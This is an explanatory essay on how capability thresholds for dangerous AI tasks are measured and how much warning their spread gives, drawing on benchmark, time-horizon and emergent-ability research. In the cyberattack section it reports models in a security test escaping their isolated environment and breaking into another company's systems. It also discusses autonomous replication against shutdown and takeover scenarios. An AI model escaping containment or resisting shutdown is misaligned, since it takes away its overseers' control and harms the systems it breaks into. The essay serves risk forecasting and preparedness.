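# The distribution of difficulty across dangerous AI tasks and how much warning it gives

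## What a capability threshold is and what counts as warning

A capability threshold is the point at which AI models, as they improve from one generation to the next, become able to do a particular task. Models could solve school arithmetic before they could solve contest mathematics, for example. For most tasks, the date matters mainly to people who want the work done, but a few tasks would be dangerous if models succeeded at them: breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or copying themselves onto unmonitored machines. Defences against these can take years to build, so governments and AI developers would like to know in advance when models will be able to do them.

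Decision-makers usually have to act before the evidence is clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Earlier warning would ease the dilemma. We can measure how much warning people actually get, at least in hindsight, but only after defining a few terms.

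### Ordering models from weaker to stronger

Saying at what point a capability arrives requires a *scaling axis*, which is any scale that orders models from weaker to stronger. Release date is the crudest, since a small, cheap model released this month can be weaker than last year's best. Researchers mostly use three others.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers know it before training starts, so they can use it for planning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But compute is only one input to a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, so two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they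 can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on results instead. It combines scores from many *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test, in that it is meant to capture broad ability and may rank a highly specialised model low even if that model is very good in its own domain. The units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences are meaningful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the statistics behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, on one scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do, but use one because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well.

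*Time horizon* measures AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, introduced it. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted each model's chance of success against the time people had needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success falls to one half. Across successive models, this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

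A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not, as is often assumed, to how long a model can work alone. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

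The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. These estimates are for software tasks, and time horizons can be much shorter on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

Still, the two result-based axes broadly agree. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

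### An example from contest mathematics

A *task threshold* is the level of general capability at which a model succeeds at a given task half the time, or at some other stated rate. A *success curve* plots success rate against a scaling axis. It stays near zero for weak models, climbs, and flattens out near 100%. The threshold is where the curve crosses 50%.

Take practice papers for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students. Epoch AI lists how many of these problems each model solved, along with its ECI. Here are five OpenAI models, each at its best listed score:

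| Model | Released | ECI | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | 6% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 47% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 141 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 91% |

The threshold for this set is an ECI of about 137. Thresholds are lower for easier mathematics and higher for harder mathematics. Models with an ECI of around 112 could already solve half of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K while solving almost none of the problems in the contest papers. GPT-5 solved only 27% of FrontierMath, a set of problems at and beyond university level.

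The threshold is less sharp than the table suggests. Three models in the same data have an ECI of almost exactly 138.6, but they solved 40%, 64% and 73% of the contest problems. A general scale locates a threshold to within a few points, and an individual model can cross it at a lower or higher score.

No model in Epoch AI's list from before September 2024 solved more than 10% of these problems, but by December o1 was far past the threshold. Someone watching only this benchmark would have had about three months between the first large jump and a model that solved most of the problems.

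### Why a test can miss the threshold

Each benchmark is informative over only part of the scale. A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

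The curve is just as flat at the bottom, which is worse for warning. If every model scores zero on a dangerous task, the threshold might be one model generation away or five.

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, by giving it tools, better instructions, further training or more computing power while it works. In a 2024 testing protocol, METR proposed judging whether that effort is adequate by asking whether another team could quickly and predictably get better results. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 40% of the contest problems when it answered directly and 69% when it could reason at length first.

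One part of elicitation is the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, including its intermediate reasoning. It is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, liken a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

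Weak elicitation always makes a threshold look further off than it is. A threshold can also look closer than it is, for instance when a model has seen the test questions in training, but a false alarm is less harmful here than a missed warning.

### Three dangerous capabilities

An impressive AI skill is not necessarily dangerous. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares each harmful outcome to a gate and each actor to someone with a partly built ladder. Money, training, equipment and materials are rungs, and AI can add more. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to bring about, not how bad it would be. In this analogy, the threshold for harm depends on the actor, so advice that gets a trained virologist over the gate may leave a novice well short of it.

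Success at a *cyberattack* means that a model, alone or in the hands of someone without the skills, gets into a computer system without permission and does something there, such as steal data or shut down a service. The work includes finding a flaw, writing code that uses it, and moving from one machine to the next. Some models have already done this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets a higher bar for catastrophe, which is that a model would have to dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable new flaws, or dramatically improve the hacking abilities of a moderately resourced state.

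Success at *help with biological weapons* means that a model's advice enables someone to produce and release a dangerous pathogen or toxin when they could not have done so without it. Karnofsky distinguishes between an amateur who could do nothing alone and a state programme that could now build something far worse, and the two have different thresholds. Both still need materials and a laboratory. Researchers can't run the real test for safety and legal reasons. As Bengio and colleagues describe, they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which don't fully measure the ability they are worried about.

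*Autonomous replication* is a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. The model would have to get computers without human help (by renting them or breaking into them), move its own files there, start the copy, and keep it running while people try to shut it down. A model that can do most of these steps but not all of them would still fail to replicate.

Musheno expects cyber capabilities to arrive first, because the whole operation takes place on computers and because training favours skills, like coding, that are easy to check. Biology has physical bottlenecks that better advice doesn't remove.

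### Warning time, access delay and the time a response takes

*Warning time* runs from the first usable sign that a dangerous capability is coming to the first model that has it. *Access delay* is the further time until people outside the developer's control can use the same capability. It ends when someone steals the model or releases a comparable *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

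Karnofsky observes that most dangerous-capability tests in 2024 were much easier than the harmful act. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but a pass doesn't clearly show whether the model is dangerous. For models that pass, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Success on easy tests can therefore serve as a first sign, and success on a limit eval is about as close as testers can get to observing the threshold.

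METR intended its 2024 protocol as a "conservative early warning". It used a graded score rather than a single alarm so that testers could track how close models were getting to the threshold. METR treated a time horizon under one hour as a safe distance, where it thought a model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe even after a further fourfold increase in training compute. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes about ten months, and better algorithms shorten that time.

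Whether either interval is long or short depends on how long a response takes. For example, suppose that models are learning to open electronic hotel locks, that testers keep a set of 40 locks, and that replacing the locks in every hotel takes 18 months.

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | The best model opens no locks | None has begun |
| June 2031 | A model opens 4 of the 40 | Warning time begins |
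| February 2032 | A developer's unreleased model opens 20 | Warning time ends after 8 months; access delay begins |
| April 2032 | The developer sells access, with filters that block lock-opening | Access delay continues |
| August 2032 | Another company publishes an open-weight model that opens 20 | Access delay ends after 6 months |

Hotels that order new locks at the first sign finish in December 2032, four months after anyone can download the capability. Hotels that wait until a model has crossed the threshold finish a year too late. In general, if *W* is the warning time, *A* is the access delay and *R* is the time the response takes, a response that starts at the first sign is ready in time if *R* ≤ *W* + *A*. A response that starts only at the threshold needs *R* ≤ *A*.

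The second condition is strict. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. An organisation can put some defences in place in that time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or patching known flaws. Other defences take longer. Musheno notes that the United States was still working on its revised rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a basic barrier to making pathogens, a year after they were due. Karnofsky's argument for commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place" depends on these slow cases, since nobody needs to plan far ahead for a measure that is quick and cheap. By the time Karnofsky wrote, in December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety policies along these lines, with risk tiers that set out which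 levels of dangerous capability call for stronger safeguards.

Access delay also protects only against outsiders. The danger from a model that copies itself or breaks out of a test begins inside the developer's own systems, so the safeguards have to be ready when the warning time ends.

Poor elicitation can eliminate the warning. Suppose the June 2031 model would have opened 20 locks with a larger token budget. Then the capability already existed on the day of the first sign, so there was no warning instead of eight months.

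The hotel locks involve one threshold. With many dangerous tasks, what matters is the *spread of thresholds*, meaning how widely they are scattered along the scaling axis. The leading models' ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, models would reach two thresholds 14 points apart about a year apart, so reaching the first would warn of the second. But ECI rises in jumps as new models are released. OpenAI's step from o3 to GPT-5 in 2025 covered more than five points, and a single release can cross every threshold within a jump like that. Are the thresholds of dangerous tasks spread out or bunched together, and could anyone tell which before the models arrived?

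## How the spread of thresholds makes progress smooth or sudden

Steady progress can bring many dangerous abilities at once if their thresholds lie close together. A small improvement takes a model past more thresholds where they are closer together. Simple statistics can express this effect in months.

### From one task to many

Educational testers developed *item response theory* to compare students who had taken different exams. It puts the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question on one scale. For an AI model with capability C, attempting a task with difficulty D, the chance of success is

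P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the chance of success is 50%, so D is the task's threshold. The slope, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as C increases. With a slope of 0.5, a model two points below the threshold succeeds 27% of the time, and one four points above it succeeds 88% of the time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this equation for the ECI, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

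If each task's curve is so steep that models below the threshold always fail and models above it always succeed, a model's score on a large set of tasks is the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below its capability. This share, as a function of capability, is called the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Treating the curves as this steep is a simplification, but not an extreme one, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the METR tasks near its time horizon.

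How fast the score rises depends on two things:

share of tasks unlocked per year = density of thresholds × speed of progress

The density is the share of tasks whose thresholds lie within the next point of the scale, and the speed is the number of points models gain per year. If the density is 2% for the next few points and models gain 14 points a year, they unlock tasks at a rate of 28% of the total a year. If the density is 10%, models gaining points at the same speed unlock tasks five times as fast.

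A model's chance of success on each task rises gradually with its capability, so a benchmark's average score rises over a somewhat wider range than its tasks' thresholds cover. Ho and colleagues treat a benchmark's slope as a measure of how varied its tasks are. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, an ECI of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

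The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. The ARC-AGI curve implies thresholds with a standard deviation of at most 9 points, and the WeirdML curve at most 23. For the contest mathematics problems in the previous section, the figure is roughly 6 to 8.

### The same progress with different spreads

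To convert points into months, we need the pace of progress, which has recently been 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimated this by fitting a line through the models that set a new ECI record when they came out. The line starts in September 2024 with the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. For earlier models and others without this ability, the pace was 6 points a year.

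The table applies the current pace to three sets of tasks with normally distributed thresholds. The last two rows assume that a release lands in the middle of the distribution, where it unlocks the most tasks.

| | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 8 | Standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 50% of tasks | 3.3 months | 8.8 months | 16.5 months |
| Time from 10% to 90% of tasks | 6.6 months | 17.6 months | 33 months |
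| Most that a 2-point release can unlock | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Most that a 5-point release can unlock | 60% | 25% | 13% |

Models improve at the same rate in both cases, but someone watching the first set would see almost no progress until models became able to do half the tasks within a few months. With the last set, they would see the number of tasks models can do rise steadily over almost three years.

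A standard deviation of 3 is smaller than that of any benchmark above, so it represents tasks of nearly equal difficulty. In the hotel lock tests, models went from 4 locks out of 40 to 20 in eight months, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points at today's pace.

How often does one release add five points? Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and the typical step from one to the next was about two points. Only o1's was larger than five. (Scores shift when Epoch AI refits the index. The step from o3 to GPT-5, more than five points in the scores cited earlier, is about three in the September 2026 data.)

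Large steps still happen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The September trend line gives 168 for that week, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. If the task thresholds have a standard deviation of 3, those six extra points can take a model from 16% of the tasks to 84%.

The speed can also change, and the move from 6 points a year to 14 cut every interval in the table by more than half. Ho and colleagues used simulated benchmark scores to test how soon someone could notice such a change. Their method typically detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace stayed the same. For tightly bunched tasks, three months is nearly the whole time between 10% and 50%.

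### Tasks made of many steps

Many dangerous acts are chains of steps, and a chain can have a sharp threshold even if AI improves slowly at every step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the same number as in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If all the steps must succeed, and they are equally hard and independent, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

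| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a long attack rises from 90% to 99%, a tester who scores single steps sees a good model get slightly better, but one who scores only complete attacks sees an ability appear where there was almost none. If each step has a slope of 0.2 on the ECI scale, that rise takes 12 points, or about ten months at the current pace. Early language models showed similar jumps when testers gave credit only for exact matches to the correct answer.

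This arithmetic assumes that a model can't recover from a failed step. If it notices the failure and can try again once, with the same independent 90% chance of success, it gets through that step 99% of the time. Its success rate on the whole attack then rises from 3% to 72%, though it is no better at any single attempt. The threshold therefore depends on whether the model can repair its mistakes during the test.

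Steps of equal difficulty are also a special case. Suppose instead that a model succeeds at 31 of the steps 99.9% of the time and at the last one 10% of the time. It completes just under 10% of attacks. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise that only to 10%, while raising success on the hard step to 50% would raise it to 48%. A chain's threshold is close to the threshold of its hardest step. Partial credit is misleading here because a model that has solved 31 of the 32 steps may still be years from solving the last.

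Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes between finding a weakness in software and building an exploit for it, and points out that a hacker needs to do both. A model that is excellent at finding weaknesses but very bad at building exploits can't complete the attack. Testing the two skills separately would show which one is holding the model back.

Models also become able to complete long chains of steps at similar times. Imagine many complex tasks, each made of 32 steps drawn at random from one pool, where the steps' thresholds have a standard deviation of 8 points. Almost every task will contain at least one very hard step, so models will become able to do the complex tasks late, on average about 14 months after a typical step. But they would then go from completing 10% of the complex tasks to 90% in about eight and a half months, compared with almost 18 for the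 single steps. We should expect a long period with few successes on tasks like these, followed by a rapid increase, even without any change in how models improve.

### General ability and separate skills

How tightly thresholds bunch also depends on how closely different skills rise together. Suppose models are four points above their general level at hacking and four points below it at biology. A hacking task and a biology task that each require a skill level of 160 will then have thresholds of 156 and 164 on the general scale, which models will reach about seven months apart. If both skills depended only on general ability, the first model able to do one task could also do the other.

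Thresholds are closer together when dangerous tasks depend on the same general ability than when they depend on separate skills. But for models to become capable of several of these tasks at about the same time, the tasks must also be about equally difficult. Even if a single general ability underlay every mathematical skill, models would still learn arithmetic years before they could do mathematical research.

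On ordinary benchmarks, the general component is strong. Ho and colleagues found that one capability number per model accounted for an average of about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. There were consistent exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's lead in software had persisted through most generations. But its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level there.

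There is less evidence for dangerous skills. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Indices for separate fields can show a sudden jump in one of them. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether hacking skill has been improving faster than general ability over several years.

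### Can gradual gains bring sudden danger?

In the density model, a particular ability can rise suddenly even while general ability rises smoothly. Some people, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, take AI's gradual improvement under the current methods as a reason to doubt that dangerous abilities will appear with little warning, but the model implies that this inference is too quick.

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrates this with chess. Computers gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. Chess ratings use essentially the same logistic equation as item response theory. Under that equation, going from a 90% expected score to 10% takes about 760 rating points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. Jones's ten years would need a faster rise, but his basic point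 is right, because the steady gains had little effect on who won for most of those four decades.

Applied to AI risk, the argument is that danger depends on whether a system can outwit the people trying to stop it. If hacking, persuasion, virus design and AI research all depend on general ability and become dangerous near the top of the human range, their thresholds may lie close together. A model could then go from winning occasionally to winning reliably in several fields within a short time.

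Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In nuclear fission, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces rises smoothly as more uranium is added, but the reaction dies out when that number is just below one and runs away when it is just above. They see a similar effect in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, but only humans have been to the moon. AI might likewise be missing one piece, such as long-term memory, and improve abruptly once a developer supplies it.

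Each of these mechanisms gives a different kind of warning. In chess, the success curve is narrow compared with the whole range of progress, so testers can see the rise coming if they measure against the right opponent. A missing piece is the hardest step of a chain, and testers can look for it separately if they know what it is. The chain reaction is a change in the speed of progress, for instance if AI models start designing better AI models, and a forecast that assumes the old speed would not predict it.

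The comparison with chimpanzees is the hardest to use because it is one event and we don't know which change caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and suggest that language may have been the critical step for humans but not for AI, which had some command of language from the start. They think the threshold could be one larger model away or another decade of research away. Their wider case that superintelligence would be fatal doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but they use the possibility of one to argue that people should act before the danger is visible.

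The main reply is that different dangers require different abilities. A model might learn to find software flaws well before it could guide laboratory work, so researchers could study and defend against the first danger before facing the second.

How much it helps that abilities arrive at different times depends on the danger. For harms that need only one ability, such as a cyberattack, it helps a lot that the others come later. A takeover that needed four abilities at once would become possible only when the last one arrived, and by then the other three would have had longer to improve. Progress in automated AI research could also shorten the time between the remaining thresholds. Testers can also study only the abilities they know to look for.

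I think the argument from gradual progress shows that a single ability can arrive suddenly. But whether several abilities arrive together depends on how spread out their thresholds are, and the chess example has only one threshold.

### Davidson's gap between some tasks and all tasks

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this spread for the whole economy. His 2023 framework ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The spread is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that could do all human jobs than one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

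Davidson's estimate of the gap runs from one to nine *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), with the most weight around four. He based the top of the range on the distance between the AI of the time and an earlier estimate for human-level AI. For the low end, he considered that people who can do many jobs and people who can do nearly all of them differ in brain size by much less than a factor of ten. He gave a range because these arguments are loose.

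We can convert the gap into time with more recent figures. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow about thirtyfold a year. At that pace, one order of magnitude takes eight months, four take 2.7 years, and nine take about six years. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and estimates for different model families range from 1 to 50.

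Davidson expected no sudden leap in the technology, but Davidson's central forecast was that AI would go from handling 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years. The forecast included a feedback loop in which AI attracts more investment and speeds up AI research. It covers jobs rather than dangerous tasks, though, and dangerous abilities could be bunched close together even if the gap between 20% and 100% of jobs is wide.

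### Where the model is weak

The first weakness is using a single axis with arbitrary units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a benchmark score of zero rarely means complete inability, and that we usually care about something other than the score.

Stretching part of the difficulty axis makes the thresholds there sparser, but models also cross that part in larger steps, so they unlock the same number of tasks per month. The spread of thresholds in months, which matters for warning time, therefore doesn't depend on the units we choose for difficulty. The units still matter for forecasting, which requires an axis along which progress is steady, so that past speed is a good guide to future speed.

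A high position on the axis also doesn't guarantee that a model can do complete jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A more serious problem for warning is that difficulty is hardest to estimate above the frontier, where the undiscovered thresholds are. Suppose the best model scores 1% on a new set of dangerous tasks. The threshold is about 22 points, or 19 months, away if the set has the slope of ARC-AGI, but 57 points, or four years, away if it has the slope of WeirdML. Nobody can estimate the slope until scores begin to rise, and by then some of the warning time has passed.

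The errors may also make a threshold look further off than it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

Better tests can reduce the problem, but Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that questions hard enough to separate the best models become increasingly expensive to write. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design: questions of similar difficulty measure precisely over a narrow range, while varied questions cover a wider range but give noisy results because there are only a few at each level. To detect a threshold while models are still far from it, testers need many tasks of varied difficulty.

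Finally, the curve can change shape. The density model assumes that each task's threshold stays fixed as models move up the scale. If a new training method helped mainly with hard tasks, models would reach those tasks' thresholds early, and performance on easy tasks would give no warning. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change after reasoning models appeared.

The analysis measured how fast success rates rose on METR's tasks, grouped by how long people take to do them. Progress seemed at first to have moved towards harder tasks. The analysis then fitted a model in which a single ability rises while task difficulties stay fixed, and calculated the model's predictions.

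| Time people need | Gain per year before reasoning models | Gain per year after | Predicted gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 points | about 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Gains are measured in percentage points of success. Most of the shift needs no special explanation, because models had run out of room to improve on the shortest tasks and the 15-to-60-minute tasks had reached the steep part of their curve. Only the longest tasks improved clearly faster than predicted.

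That excess might have come from the software around the models, since newer models usually run with newer tools. So Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer directly. They estimated the ability of 66 models from 705 easy and medium problems, then checked whether the models did better than expected on 350 hard ones. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% predicted from the earlier pattern.

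If that gain applied to a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, it would bring the threshold forward by about two ECI points, or less than two months. But the gain seemed to grow during the period studied, and it was concentrated in the strongest reasoning models. Without OpenAI's models, the estimated gain fell by about two thirds. The result is also limited to programming contests. The study couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools on long tasks that models carry out with tools, which is where the excess in METR's data appeared.

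## "Emergent abilities" in early language models

The first big dispute over sudden abilities was about models that companies trained between roughly 2020 and 2022. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this. Researchers knew that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. On some tasks, though, successively larger models scored no better than chance until one did far better. The arithmetic and exam questions in those tests are easy for current models, but the results still let us compare what people predicted with what happened.

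### What counted as emergent

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured scale by training compute and looked for success rates that stay at chance and then rise well above it as scale increases. Most of the tests used *few-shot prompting*, in which the prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the question. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

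| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 1.3 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 50 |
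| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 250 |

The last task took about 190 times as much compute as the first, which is a little over three years of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. So even the abilities that looked most sudden did not all appear at the same time.

However, the scale is coarse. The larger GPT-3 model in the table used 13 times as much compute as the smaller one, a gap of about 19 months at the same pace. An ability could have risen gradually across that gap and still looked like a jump. Performance also rises above chance before it reaches the 50% task threshold, so a finer scale might have given some warning.

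The one forecast that Wei and colleagues discuss was wrong. GPT-3 had failed the Word in Context test, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Two years later, PaLM passed the test with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

The scale at which abilities appeared also varied between models. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 and another large model scored near chance, but a version of PaLM with less than half as many parameters did better. Techniques for bringing out abilities also worked only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat asking for the answer directly only above about 10²³ operations of training compute. A developer who tried this on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

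### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the answer has L digits. If the digits are independent and the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, then

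accuracy ≈ p^L

This is the same arithmetic as for an attack made of many steps, so accuracy can jump while p rises smoothly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues for one of the best-known jumps, in three-digit addition. The last column below is calculated backwards from those scores, treating every answer as three independent digits.

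| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy on whole answers rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which looks like a takeoff. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so progress slowed on that measure.

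Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many corrections each one needed, the jumps became smooth improvements.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that with enough questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets 30% of digits right will answer 0.24% of questions correctly if each answer has five digits. It would score zero on a 100-question test 78% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer. For tasks like arithmetic, where adding questions takes almost no effort, testers can get earlier warning by using longer tests.

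The same pattern held in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. One required the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. On six tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was improving while their scores were still flat. But they pointed out that they couldn't predict from this where the scores would start to rise.

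### Does a smoother score give warning?

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the result as a possible reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper claimed only that some reported jumps were artefacts, and left open whether others were real. A smoother score is reassuring about dangerous abilities only if partial success is what matters for harm, and it helps forecasters only if testers can measure it before the jump.

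In arithmetic, partial success is worth little. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. An exploit with one wrong memory address may also do nothing. For such tasks, the jump in complete successes is a real jump in what people can do with the model, even if every component improves gradually. Fraud is different because messages that fool slightly more people do slightly more damage.

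Whether testers can measure the smooth score in advance depends on the task. They can for addition, where a model that gets 1% of answers right already gets about a fifth of the digits right. Multiple-choice tests are harder. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual questions across five families of models. In a set of science questions, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, rose reliably with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. The probabilities of the wrong options also change as models improve, so a forecaster has to predict those too, and switching to a continuous score didn't solve this problem.

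Many dangerous tasks have no single correct text to compare an answer with. For example, a program can break into a computer in many ways. Testers can score each step instead, but the score on the hardest step may stay at zero until late.

Some jumps may also remain when the scoring method changes. Berti and colleagues list several, including French-to-English translation under BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching phrases. That example is weak, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that BLEU itself turns small changes in error rate into large changes in score. Studies that tracked models through training provide better evidence.

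### Forecasts from loss, from other models and from fine-tuning

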